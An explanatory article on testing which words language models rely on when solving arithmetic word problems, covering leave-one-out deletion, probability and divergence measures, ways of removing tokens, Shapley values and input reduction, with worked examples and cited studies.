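# Testing which words a language model depends on in arithmetic word problems

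## What does removing a word from a math problem test?

A math word problem describes a small calculation in ordinary language. For example, someone has some apples, gives a few away and buys more, and the reader works out how many they have at the end. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer grade-school word problems correctly almost every time, but a correct answer doesn't show which parts of the text produced it. The model may have followed the story step by step, just added the two numbers it found, or reproduced the answer to a similar problem from its training data. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers use input perturbation tests, in which they make a small, deliberate change to the input, often to a single word, then run the model again and check whether the answer changes.

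### How a language model produces an answer

Before a language model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model on the text again. A written answer takes many such steps. The whole problem normally stays in the input at every step, so any word in it could in principle shift the probability of any token in the answer. A word could also make "18" less probable while leaving it as the model's answer.

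Most models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each line becomes input for the lines that follow, so a model can work out 2 × 6 on one line and add the result on the next. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions, compared with 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. Testers used to have to ask for the working, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are trained to write it unprompted (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*).

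Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI drew those test problems from GSM8K, a public dataset they released with the same paper. Most perturbation tests on word problems start from it. It contains about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, each with a solution in plain language. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints a typical one: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so she sold 48 + 24 = 72. The answer depends on the word "half". Replacing it with "twice" would make the total 144, and removing it would make the total 96.

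By early 2025 the leading models scored around 95% on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting it. It is now a poor way to compare those models, but it is useful for perturbation tests because a tester can start from problems the model already gets right. The problems have been public since 2021, however, so they may be in a model's training data. Some also contain errors before any word is removed. Cobbe and colleagues put the share with serious errors below 2%, but Vendrow and colleagues found errors in about 5%, including a problem that has no right answer because it begins with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty.

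### One problem and four edits

Take a problem in the GSM8K style:

"Emma has 12 apples. She gives 6 to Ben, then buys twice as many as she gave away. How many apples does she have now?"

Emma has 12 − 6 = 6 apples after the gift and buys 2 × 6 = 12 more, so she ends with 18. In general, if she starts with *a* apples, gives away *g* and buys *k* times as many as she gave away, she ends with *a* − *g* + *kg*.

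Deleting a word means removing it and closing the gap. Deleting "now" leaves the answer at 18, so "now" is an incidental word, one whose removal doesn't change the correct answer. If "twice" is deleted, Emma buys only as many apples as she gave away, so *k* falls to 1 and the answer becomes 12. If "6" is deleted, the size of the gift is unknown, and the formula gives 12 − *g* + 2*g* = 12 + *g*, which could be any whole number from 12 to 24. "Twice" and "6" are both needed words, because removing a needed word either changes the correct answer or leaves the problem without one. The missing "6" is easier to notice, since "She gives to Ben" is visibly incomplete, while "Then buys as many as she gave away" reads normally.

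The last edit is a substitution. Change "twice" to "half" and Emma buys 3 apples, for a total of 9.

Suppose a model answers 18 after every edit. It is right after the first edit and wrong after the other three. A model whose answer changes every time isn't necessarily better, since it is wrong when "now" is removed and may give the wrong number after the other edits. A tester therefore has to compare each result to what a perfect solver would do with the edited text, meaning a solver that follows the words on the page and adds nothing to them. The table shows this comparison for a model that answered 18 to the original problem.

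| Edit | Perfect solver | Model still answers 18 | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental word removed ("now") | 18 | Right | Wrong: the lost word, or the disturbance to the sentence, moved the output |
| Needed word removed ("twice") | 12 | Wrong: the output does not follow the text | Right only if the new answer is 12 |
| Needed word removed ("6") | No single answer | Wrong: nothing in the text fixes 18 | Right if the model points out the gap; a different number is a guess |
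| Meaning-preserving edit ("twice as many as" becomes "double the number") | 18 | Right | Wrong: a change of wording moved the output |
| Meaning-changing edit ("twice" becomes "half") | 9 | Wrong: the output does not follow the text | Right only if the new answer is 9 |

A flip is a change in the model's answer between the original problem and the edited one. Studies often report the number of flips, and the table shows why that number means little unless you know which kind of edit caused them.

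The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check how two outputs of a program should relate without knowing the correct output for either. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought it to language processing with two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the output should not change. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not affect the model's rating of how positive the tweet is. In a directional test, the output should change in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one, so adding "You are lame." should not make the rating more positive. They also showed that accuracy scores can hide failures. One model scored 91.3% at recognizing duplicate questions but failed 78% of a set of simple cases where the questions differed by one modifier, such as whether someone is a photographer or an accredited photographer.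 Arithmetic allows a stricter check than sentiment does, because the tester can usually work out the exact answer to the edited problem.

A person can work out by hand which words Emma's problem needs, but for thousands of problems, researchers automate the decision. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a procedure that removes one sentence containing a digit, other than the question, and asks a language model whether the rest is still solvable. If it is not, the sentence counts as essential, and otherwise as redundant. This is quick, but every misjudgment by the labeling model puts an item in the wrong row of the table.

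The row for the missing "6" needs the most care because the right response is not a number. A good solver could ask how many apples Emma gave away, or reply that she has 12 plus that many. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) prints sample responses to problems with a premise missing. The ordinary models soon spot the gap and decline to answer or ask for more information, while the reasoning models write at great length and end with an absurd or invented answer. These samples come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and they don't show how often this happens. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) includes a similar case, in which the relation that fixed a seating order was removed. The response treats "sitting with" as if it settled the order and names a definite person in the middle.

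### Relevance, sensitivity and use

If removing a word changes the model's answer, that does not by itself show that the model understood the word. At least three separate claims are involved, and they are easy to confuse.

A word is relevant to a problem if removing it changes the correct answer. "Twice" is relevant in this sense, and a tester can establish that before running any model. Sensitivity is a property of the model's behavior, and a tester needs two runs, one with the word and one without, to see whether the output changes. Whether the model uses the word correctly depends on how it produced its answer. "Twice" should lead it to double the 6 apples Emma gave away, not the 12 she started with.

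A model's answer may not change when relevant information is removed. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) show this outside arithmetic in *Load-Bearing Context*, using 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In these puzzles, the solver sees sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and has to translate new ones. Before running any model, they looked for example sentences containing a word that some question required and no other example supplied, and found at least one in 46 of the puzzles. In one puzzle, the Pali word for "is" occurs in a single example, and two questions depend on it. They then deleted examples and told three frontier models to abstain when the information was insufficient. The models rarely abstained and often still gave the correct translation.

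Those answers must have come from something other than the deleted example, possibly knowledge of the language, memory of a published puzzle, or a good inference from related words that remained. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to know which, and they concede that their criterion is rough because it compares whole written words and can miss a stem that appears elsewhere in another form. The same uncertainty applies to word problems, since a model that answers 72 to Natalia's problem with "half" deleted may have seen the original in training.

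Showing that a model uses a word properly is harder than showing that its answer is sensitive to the word. In Emma's problem, *a* − *g* + 2*g* equals *a* + *g*, so a model that merely adds the two numbers in the text also gets 18. Deleting "twice" exposes this shortcut, which still gives 18 when the answer should be 12. But a model could also add the numbers and halve the sum if the word "half" appears. On the version with "half", this gives (12 + 6) / 2 = 9, which is correct even though the model never calculated how many apples Emma bought. Changing the numbers exposes this second shortcut, because if Emma starts with 20 apples, the right answer is 20 − 6 + 3 = 17 and the shortcut gives 13. One correct change in the answer is therefore weak evidence of proper use, and correct changes across many versions with different numbers are much stronger evidence.

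Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, separate a problem into its numbers, its arithmetic operations and the remaining wording, and change them in controlled ways. For example, they change the numbers while keeping the result the same. If Emma instead has 10 apples and gives away 8, she still ends with 10 − 8 + 16 = 18. If the model's answer changes, the numbers are affecting it in some way other than through the correct result.

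They use "sensitivity" more narrowly than the sense above, to mean responding correctly when the right answer changes. They contrast it with robustness, which means staying steady when the right answer does not change. They tested thirteen models of the GPT-2 to GPT-3 era on short problems with two or three numbers. Among the models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), the larger ones tended to be more sensitive than the smaller ones but not necessarily more robust. The largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 models improved sharply on both, though their robustness fell as the problems got more complicated.

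### Where the tests come from

Researchers explained models by removing parts of their input before applying the method to word problems. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and watched the output of an image classifier to find out whether it was locating the object or relying on the surroundings. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) applied a similar method to sentences in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, leaving out one word at a time and measuring how much the network's internal summary of the sentence changed. Their network matched captions to images, and when they dropped "baby" from a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, it retrieved a picture of a grown man lying on a bed.

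Later the same year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) turned erasure into a general method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They scored each word by how much its removal lowered the probability of the correct label, and also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the model's decision. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One such word was "bonehead", in a review praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

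They used film and hotel reviews, and compared every shortened review with the label of the original. That is reasonable for reviews, because a review minus one word usually deserves the same rating. The same comparison is misleading for Emma's problem, because removing "twice" changes the problem, and a good solver should then give 18 a lower probability.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that remove part of the input. They traced the shared logic of these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect and attributes the difference in outcome to it. Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, tested small neural networks trained on arithmetic problems by removing words from their input. They found that one network still produced correct equations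 from text no person could understand.

The method has changed little since. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write it as *d*(M(*x*), M(*x* \ *x̃*)), the difference between a model's output on an input *x* and its output on the same input without some tokens *x̃*. Their results also suggest why testers remove words instead of asking the model which ones mattered. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the hint changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in about half of them. Without special training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

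## How is a model's dependence on one word measured?

The standard measurement is the leave-one-out test, which takes one word out of an otherwise intact problem and compares the model's output with and without it. For Emma's problem it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the intact problem and record the output.
2. Take out the first word, "Emma", leave the rest alone and run the model again.
3. Compare the two outputs. The difference is the score of "Emma".
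4. Put "Emma" back, take out "has", and repeat until every word has a score.

The tester puts each word back before removing the next, so each score measures the effect of removing a single word from the complete problem. Removing words without putting them back is a different test, called input reduction. A text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs, so Emma's 25-word problem takes 26. Each occurrence of a repeated word gets its own score, so "apples", which appears twice, gets two.

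The tester must also decide what counts as one word. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, measures what drives a model's choice between two flights. The paper treats "$200" or "5 hours" as one item because a value and its unit have a single meaning together.

Covert and colleagues classify removal tests by how they remove a feature, which model behavior they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score. Two leave-one-out scores for the word "twice" are not comparable if one tester deleted the word and counted wrong answers while the other hid it and measured probabilities.

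### Measuring the change

Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret. Models often draw their tokens at random, so the tester runs each version of the problem several times:

change in accuracy = share correct with the word − share correct without it

Suppose a model solves Emma's problem in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 9 of 20 after "now" is removed. Its accuracy falls by 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 0.13, so a drop of 0.45 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a loss of one or two correct answers could easily be. Testing all 25 words this way, including runs of the original problem, takes 26 × 20 = 520 runs.

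When the tester changes a needed word such as "twice", the score also depends on which answer the tester marks as correct. If the change moves the correct answer from 18 to 12, a perfect solver's score drops from 100% to 0% when the tester still marks 18 as correct, but stays at 100% when the tester marks 12 as correct.

Taking the most probable token at every step removes the randomness, so one run per version is enough. Li and colleagues record from such a comparison whether the answer changed and what the new answer is. But a single right-or-wrong result is coarse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, point out that leave-one-out can then only classify each word as critical or irrelevant.

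A finer measure is the probability of the correct answer:

change in probability = P(18 | problem) − P(18 | problem without word *k*)

If the probability of 18 falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the change is 0.30, even though 18 is still the model's most probable answer. But equal changes in probability aren't equally important. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.46 are both 0.04, but the first makes an error five times as likely, while the second makes it only slightly more likely. Mohammadi therefore uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. On that scale the two falls are 1.65 and 0.16.

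This is simplest when the answer is the next thing the model writes. If the model writes out its working first, the probability of 18 depends on that working, so the tester has to sample many solutions, hold one solution fixed, or tell the model to answer at once. Mohammadi switched reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, so that the first token was the answer. That is reasonable for a choice between flights, but in arithmetic it changes the ability being tested, because a model that needs to write out its working may fail without it.

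A third measure compares the whole next-token distribution at one point in the text. Call the distribution P with the word present and Q with the word removed, and let M be their average, M(*w*) = ½[P(*w*) + Q(*w*)]. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(*w*) log[P(*w*)/M(*w*)] + ½ Σ Q(*w*) log[Q(*w*)/M(*w*)]

where each sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69 nats, when they have no token in common. Suppose the model is about to write its total and gives 18 a probability of 0.9 and 12 a probability of 0.1, and that both become 0.5 after the removal. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, the two sums come to 0.116 and 0.087, and the divergence is about 0.10 nats.

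In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) apply this measure inside the chain of thought. For each word the model writes, they remove each earlier word in turn and compare the next-token distributions with and without it. They call a word a "pivot word" if removing it changes the most probable next token and either the old or the new most probable token is the one the model actually wrote. They add this second condition because a distribution can shift a lot among tokens that have nothing to do with the text.

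The size of the divergence does not determine whether the most likely token flips. If the probabilities of two tokens move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the most likely token changes, but the divergence is only 0.0002 nats. If they move from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.08 nats, 400 times as large, and the most likely token stays the same. A count of flips may therefore include many near-ties, which readers can't identify unless the tester also reports how far the probabilities moved.

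Testing every pair of words is expensive as well. A chain of thought of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the length. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a fourth measure, which scores a complete response at once. Take the response that the model gave to the intact problem, with tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, and average their log-probabilities:

L(problem) = (1/*m*) Σ log P(*s*ⱼ | problem, *s*₁ … *s*ⱼ₋₁)

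influence of word *k* = | L(problem without word *k*) − L(problem) |

If the mean log-probability falls from −0.20 to −0.35, the influence is 0.15 nats per token. A typical token is then about 14% less probable, and a 40-token response loses 6 nats in total, making it about 400 times less probable. Jiang and colleagues examine words that score at least 0.1. They ignore the sign, so a word also counts as influential if the response becomes more probable without it. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) keeps the sign and uses the total instead of the mean, so its scores tend to be larger for longer responses.

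### Scoring the old response or generating a new one

Accuracy and the log-probability score can give different results. To measure accuracy, the tester has the model answer every edited problem. The log-probability score requires no new answers, because the tester keeps the model's response to the original problem and computes how probable that response would have been after the edited one.

Suppose the model's solution to Emma's problem is 40 tokens long and includes the line "She buys 2 × 6 = 12". If "twice" is deleted from the problem, a good solver writing a new solution will say that she buys 6 apples and ends with 12. If the old solution is scored on the edited problem instead, most of the loss falls on the "2" in "2 × 6", because nothing in the edited problem implies doubling. The "12" is still nearly certain because it comes right after "2 × 6 =", and the final 18 is nearly certain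 because it follows from the line before it. If the probability of the "2" drops from 0.90 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the loss is 2.89 nats. Averaged over 40 tokens, that is 0.07 nats per token, which is below the cutoff of 0.1 even though deleting "twice" changes the correct answer.

The opposite can happen with an incidental word. Removing "now" may make the model more likely to phrase its solution differently, which lowers the probability of the old wording even though a new solution would still end in 18.

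Scoring a fixed response can test whether a word influenced the text the model wrote. To find out what the model would have answered without the word, the tester has to generate a new response, which takes longer. Jiang and colleagues timed the open-weight model Qwen-3.5-4B on five GSM8K questions. On average, it took 3.4 seconds to generate one response and 1.9 seconds in total to score that response with each word of the prompt removed separately. Generating a new response for each removal would mean writing dozens of solutions per question.

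The choice also depends on whether the tester can get the model's probabilities. Open-weight models give exact probabilities. As Mohammadi notes, closed models often return no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens, so the tester has to estimate them by sampling many answers.

Tests that generate new responses also need a way to compare texts. *TokenSHAP* (2024) generates a new response to each shortened prompt, converts the responses into lists of numbers, and computes each one's cosine similarity to the original response, a standard measure of how alike two texts are. This makes sense for open-ended writing, but in arithmetic, "She has 18 apples" and "She has 12 apples" would probably score as nearly identical, so it is better to extract the final numbers and compare those.

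### Ways of taking a word out

There are several ways to remove "twice" from Emma's problem, and they don't all leave the same problem behind. The difference depends on how a model uses earlier words. Current language models are transformers, which compute a key and a value for each token at every layer. When a transformer processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. This process, called attention, moves information from one token to those after it. By the time the model has processed "as many as she gave away", those words may already carry the information that she doubled the number.

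| Way of removing "twice" | What stays in place | What later tokens can still carry |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The other words, with the later ones moved up | Nothing from the word |
| Placeholder, such as an underscore or a mask symbol | The order of the words and a visible gap | Nothing from the word, but the placeholder is new input |
| Neutral word, such as "exactly" | The order of the words and normal grammar | Nothing from the word, but the substitute has a meaning of its own |
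| Blocking attention to the word | The position of every token | Nothing, if the block covers every layer from the start. Otherwise, whatever they took in before it began |
| Zeroing the word's stored keys and values | The position of every token | Whatever the later words of the problem took in while the model read it |

Of the methods in the table, deletion removes the most, and anyone with access to a chatbot can do it. However, it changes the positions of later tokens and may make the sentence ungrammatical. As with every method in the table, the missing word may also be predictable from the words around it.

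Replacing a word with a placeholder shows that something is missing, which can change the correct answer. The answer is 12 when "twice" is deleted, but a careful solver who reads "Then buys _ as many as she gave away" would ask what the missing word was. It is therefore a mistake to mark the placeholder version against 12.

Mohammadi, who replaces missing words with underscores, also warns that a model can react strongly to a line of them. The 2026 revision of that paper repeats the analysis with other replacements for one open-weight model, Qwen 3.8 27B. With underscores, prices and travel times received 19.1% of the credit for the model's choice. Across versions with an empty string, random tokens or a different scale for the response, their share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. Most of the credit still went elsewhere, but the exact percentage varied, and the test involved flight choices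 with many words missing at once.

Replacing a word with a neutral one keeps the sentence readable. "Exactly as many as she gave away" is grammatical and makes the answer 12. The number 6 could be replaced with "some", as in "She gives some to Ben". But no substitute is perfectly neutral. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two effects of any replacement: "deletion", the loss of the original information, and "spoofing", in which the replacement feeds the model false information. Replacing "6" with "5" has both effects, since it removes the original number and supplies a false one.

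The last two methods leave the text unchanged and act inside the network, so they require an open-weight model. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compares blocking with deletion by applying each to all the function words, such as "the" and "of", in a test of whether models score grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell further when the words were deleted than when they stayed in place but could not exchange information with other tokens. The models therefore made some use of the positions themselves, so part of a deletion effect can come from moving the other words. The results with blocking varied more between training runs.

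Zeroing acts on the keys and values that a model stores after reading the problem, and its effect differs slightly from that of blocking. Suppose a later token gives three earlier words matching scores of 2, 1 and 1. Attention turns these into weights of 58%, 21% and 21%. Blocking the first word leaves the other two with 50% each. Setting its key to zero only lowers its score to 0, so it keeps 16% of the weight. That 16% contributes nothing because the word's value is also zero, but the other words get only 42% each, so they contribute less than they would if the first word were absent.

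Zeros can also be a form of spoofing. Li and Janson disabled components of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, while it completed sentences with the right person's name, and looked for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zeros did, so the rest came from the zeros themselves rather than from lost information. This figure doesn't carry over directly to word tests, because they disabled whole components rather than the record of a single word.

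The bigger limitation of zeroing is that it can happen after information from the word has spread to other words. Suppose the keys and values for "twice" are set to zero after the model has read the whole problem, and the model still answers 18. The model may not have used "twice", or it may have used information about the doubling that was stored at "as many" during reading. Zeroing can't separate these explanations, but deletion can, because the model never reads the word.

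Jiang and colleagues use both methods for different purposes. They delete words to find the influential ones, then zero the stored entries of one chosen word and have the model answer again with the original question still in its input. When they repeated the search with zeroing instead of deletion, it chose the same word on 90.3% of GSM8K questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B. This agreement is good but covers only the chosen word, the most influential of those the model itself classified as unimportant, so it doesn't show that the two methods would rank all the words alike.

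Stored keys and values also reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out. They don't depend on later tokens, so when the tester deletes the twentieth word, those stored for the first nineteen can be reused. Liu and colleagues calculate that this saves about half of the computation and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. They also found that small models gave scores close to those of a much larger model from the same family, though their tests removed sentences and paragraphs from documents, not words from arithmetic problems.

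*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate all the scores for very long prompts, though a 25-word problem doesn't need it. The number of runs is on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε is the error the tester will accept, and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The guarantee assumes that joint effects among many tokens are small. The method removes a token by gradually turning down the attention to it.

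### Words that duplicate each other

Leave-one-out has a blind spot that no choice of measure or removal method fixes. Take this problem:

"A baker has a dozen (12) eggs and uses 4. How many are left?"

The answer is 8. If the tester removes either "a dozen" or "(12)", the other still gives the number of eggs. A model that reads either expression correctly answers 8 both times, so both get a score of 0. By these scores, the model doesn't depend on the number of eggs, but if the tester removes both expressions, the problem has no answer.

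The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the members of a group, handles this case. Start from a text without the items in question and add them one at a time, noting how much the result improves as each one arrives. Do this for every possible order, and average. For item *i* among *n* items,

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [ v(items before *i*, plus *i*) − v(items before *i*) ]

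where the sum runs over all *n*! orders and v is the result for a given set of items. Let v be 1 if the model answers 8 and 0 if it doesn't, and keep the rest of the baker's problem in place throughout. Then v is 0 with neither expression, and 1 with either or both. There are two orders:

- "a dozen" and then "(12)": "a dozen" raises v from 0 to 1, and "(12)" adds nothing.
- "(12)" and then "a dozen": "(12)" raises v from 0 to 1, and "a dozen" adds nothing.

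Each expression contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The two values add up to the whole difference between 0 and 1.

The leave-one-out score is one term in the Shapley value, the contribution an item makes when it is added last. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that, for *n* items, this term has a weight of only 1/*n*, and that the two measures are equal only in special cases.

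Leave-one-out has the opposite problem when two items are useless without each other. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes the simplest form of this case, and "12" and "6" are such a pair in Emma's problem. The model needs both numbers to answer correctly, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1, provided the model doesn't guess. The scores add up to 2, although there is only one correct answer to credit. The Shapley value again gives each item ½.

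That creates a difficulty for Shapley values too, because duplicates and partners come out the same. What separates them is the effect of adding an item alone, with the other one absent:

| Pair | Leave-one-out score of each | Effect of each alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dozen" and "(12)": either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| "12" and "6" in Emma's problem: both are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |

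Mohammadi reports all three numbers for each word, and they differ in practice. Removing one price or travel time from the complete flight question changed the answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value also averages over versions in which most of the question is missing, where a lone "$200" means little, as would a lone "twice". This averaging is a reason to prefer leave-one-out, and to check for duplicates separately, when testing how much a model relies on a word in the problem as written.

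The number of runs is another reason. An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every subset of the n words, which takes 2ⁿ runs. For the 25 words of Emma's problem, that is 33,554,432 runs, compared with 26 for leave-one-out. In practice, testers sample some of the orders in which the words can be added. Mohammadi used 1,000 random orders for a flight question with 49 items, which still took tens of thousands of runs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky caution that the accuracy guarantees for such estimates can be quite loose.

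If a model's answers are random, the Shapley values need not add up to the total. The same subset appears in many orders, and the contributions no longer cancel if the model gives a different answer each time. Naudot and colleagues restore the sum by storing the first result for each subset and reusing it, but a result from a single run may still be a fluke.

They also describe a compromise in which a small window slides along the text. The calculation is exact for the items inside the window, and everything outside stays in place. A window of one item is ordinary leave-one-out. A window of two detects "a dozen (12)" because the expressions are adjacent, but it gives each ¼ instead of ½, since each also falls in a window where the other is outside and makes it redundant. It would miss a duplicate two sentences away.

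For a short problem, a tester can try removing each word and each pair of words. Emma's problem has 300 pairs, so the full test takes 326 runs. If removing two words together changes the answer but removing either one alone does not, the two words may be duplicates. This test still misses information that the problem gives three times, as in "a dozen (12, or twelve) eggs".

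## How much of a problem can be removed before the answer changes?

Testers find out how little text a model can answer from by removing the whole question, every noun and verb, or one word after another until the answer is wrong. Researchers first ran these tests on small neural networks trained only to solve word problems. Those solvers are now obsolete, but they show how a model can still answer correctly after most of the text is removed.

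### Removing the question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, removed the question from each test problem and kept the story. They used two collections of elementary problems in English, MAWPS with 2,373 problems and ASDiv-A with 1,218. Their solvers convert each problem into an equation, such as 8 − 3, which a program then evaluates. They trained the solvers on complete problems. A test problem might state that Jack had 8 pens, Mary had 5 and Jack gave 3 to Mary, with nothing to indicate whose pens to count.

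Without the question, the best solver, Graph2Tree, still answered 77.7% of the MAWPS problems correctly, compared with 88.7% with it. On ASDiv-A, it scored 64.4% without the question and 82.2% with it. These losses of 11 and 18 percentage points show that the question made some difference, though later work sometimes calls the accuracies similar. With the question restored, Graph2Tree solved 92.8% of the ASDiv-A problems it had answered correctly without the question, and 63.3% of those it had missed.

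Patel and colleagues also built a solver that receives the words of a problem but not their order. It scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A, and usually based its equation on a single word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The solver put all its attention on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. In an altered version, John delivers 24 letters in all and the question asks how many houses he visited. The solver again relied on "every" and multiplied 3 by 24 to get 72, but the correct answer is 8.

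The SVAMP test set, which contains 1,000 variations on 100 ASDiv-A problems, was designed to make such shortcuts fail. Some variations keep the story and change the question. Asking for Mary's pens instead of Jack's, for example, changes the answer from 8 − 3 = 5 to 5 + 3 = 8, so a solver that ignores the question can't get both right. Other variations change a fact in the story, reorder it or add an irrelevant number. Graph2Tree, trained on both older collections, scored 43.8% on SVAMP with the question and 30.8% without it. The solver without word order scored 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% from always choosing the most common form of equation. Graph2Tree scored 78.3% on SVAMP problems with two numbers but only 25.4% on those with three, so a large part of its difficulty was choosing which numbers to use.

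### Removing nouns, verbs and everything else

Newcomb and Kalita removed whole parts of speech from the test problems for the simplest of these solvers, a recurrent network that reads a problem one word at a time. Placeholders such as "number0" and "number1" replaced the numbers, so the solver had no information about their size. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer to the original problem.

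| Test problems | Accuracy on MAWPS | Accuracy on ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| Prepositions removed | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| Verbs removed | 80.6% | 61.3% |
| Nouns removed | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Nouns and verbs removed | 55.3% | 51.9% |
| Only nouns and number placeholders left | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Only number placeholders left | 12.2% | 17.1% |

These figures follow the results table in the paper. Its text gives slightly higher accuracies for complete problems, 86.5% and 72.4%.

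The solver answered more than half the problems correctly after all nouns and verbs were removed, but the remaining words sometimes still hinted at the operation. In one problem, Virginia starts with some eggs and Amy takes some away. Without nouns and verbs, it reads "with number0 . number1 away . How many with ?" A reader can't tell what to count, but "away" still suggests subtraction. Newcomb and Kalita suspect that the solver relied on such trigger words, for example "more" and "together" for addition or "each" for multiplication and division.

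Nouns and verbs also partly substituted for each other on MAWPS, a redundancy that leave-one-out testing misses. Removing the nouns lowered the score by 15.8 points and removing the verbs lowered it by 5.1, but removing both lowered it by 30.4, more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Given only number placeholders, the solver scored 17.1% on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues report that always choosing the most common form of equation scores higher, at 21.2%, so Newcomb and Kalita's suggestion that the 17.1% may mean this solver relied less on words seems doubtful. The same rule scores 17.7% on MAWPS, which contains only 39 forms of equation, some much more common than others. A solver given a few trigger words therefore has a fair chance of choosing the right form, which makes a right answer from a fragment of a problem less surprising.

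### Removing words until the answer fails

Removing a part of speech takes the same kind of word from every problem. Input reduction instead searches each problem separately for words the solver can do without. Newcomb and Kalita adapted the method from Shi Feng and colleagues' *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018):

1. Run the solver on the complete problem and check that its answer is correct.
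2. Try removing each remaining word in turn, and record the solver's confidence each time.
3. Permanently remove the word whose loss lowers the confidence least.
4. If the answer is still correct, go back to step 2. If it is wrong, stop.

Their confidence score is the average probability that the solver gives to the parts of its equation. For a problem of *n* different words, a full search takes up to *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 trial removals, or 325 for 25 words. The search never restores a word, so it may miss a shorter fragment that would also work.

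In the main example, Emily collects some cards, her father gives her more, and Bruce has some apples. The question asks how many cards Emily has, so the correct equation is number0 + number1. Removing a word in this example deletes every occurrence of that word.

| Words removed so far | Text left | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The complete problem | 0.999997 | Right |
| does, has, how, collects, 's, Emily, gives, more | "number0 cards . father number1 . Bruce number2 apples . many cards have ?" | 0.999995 | Right |
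| Also father, have, many, the question mark, cards | "number0 . number1 . Bruce number2 apples ." | 0.995461 | Right |
| Also Bruce | "number0 . number1 . number2 apples ." | 0.944366 | Wrong |

By the second row, the problem no longer indicates that the father gave Emily anything. By the third, the question and the cards are gone too. The solver still added the right two numbers until "Bruce" was removed. In the complete problem "Bruce" is incidental, since Emily has the same number of cards whoever owns the apples. Perhaps the solver had learned to leave out a number that follows a new name, but one example can't establish that. It does show that the last word left in input reduction may be one the original problem doesn't need.

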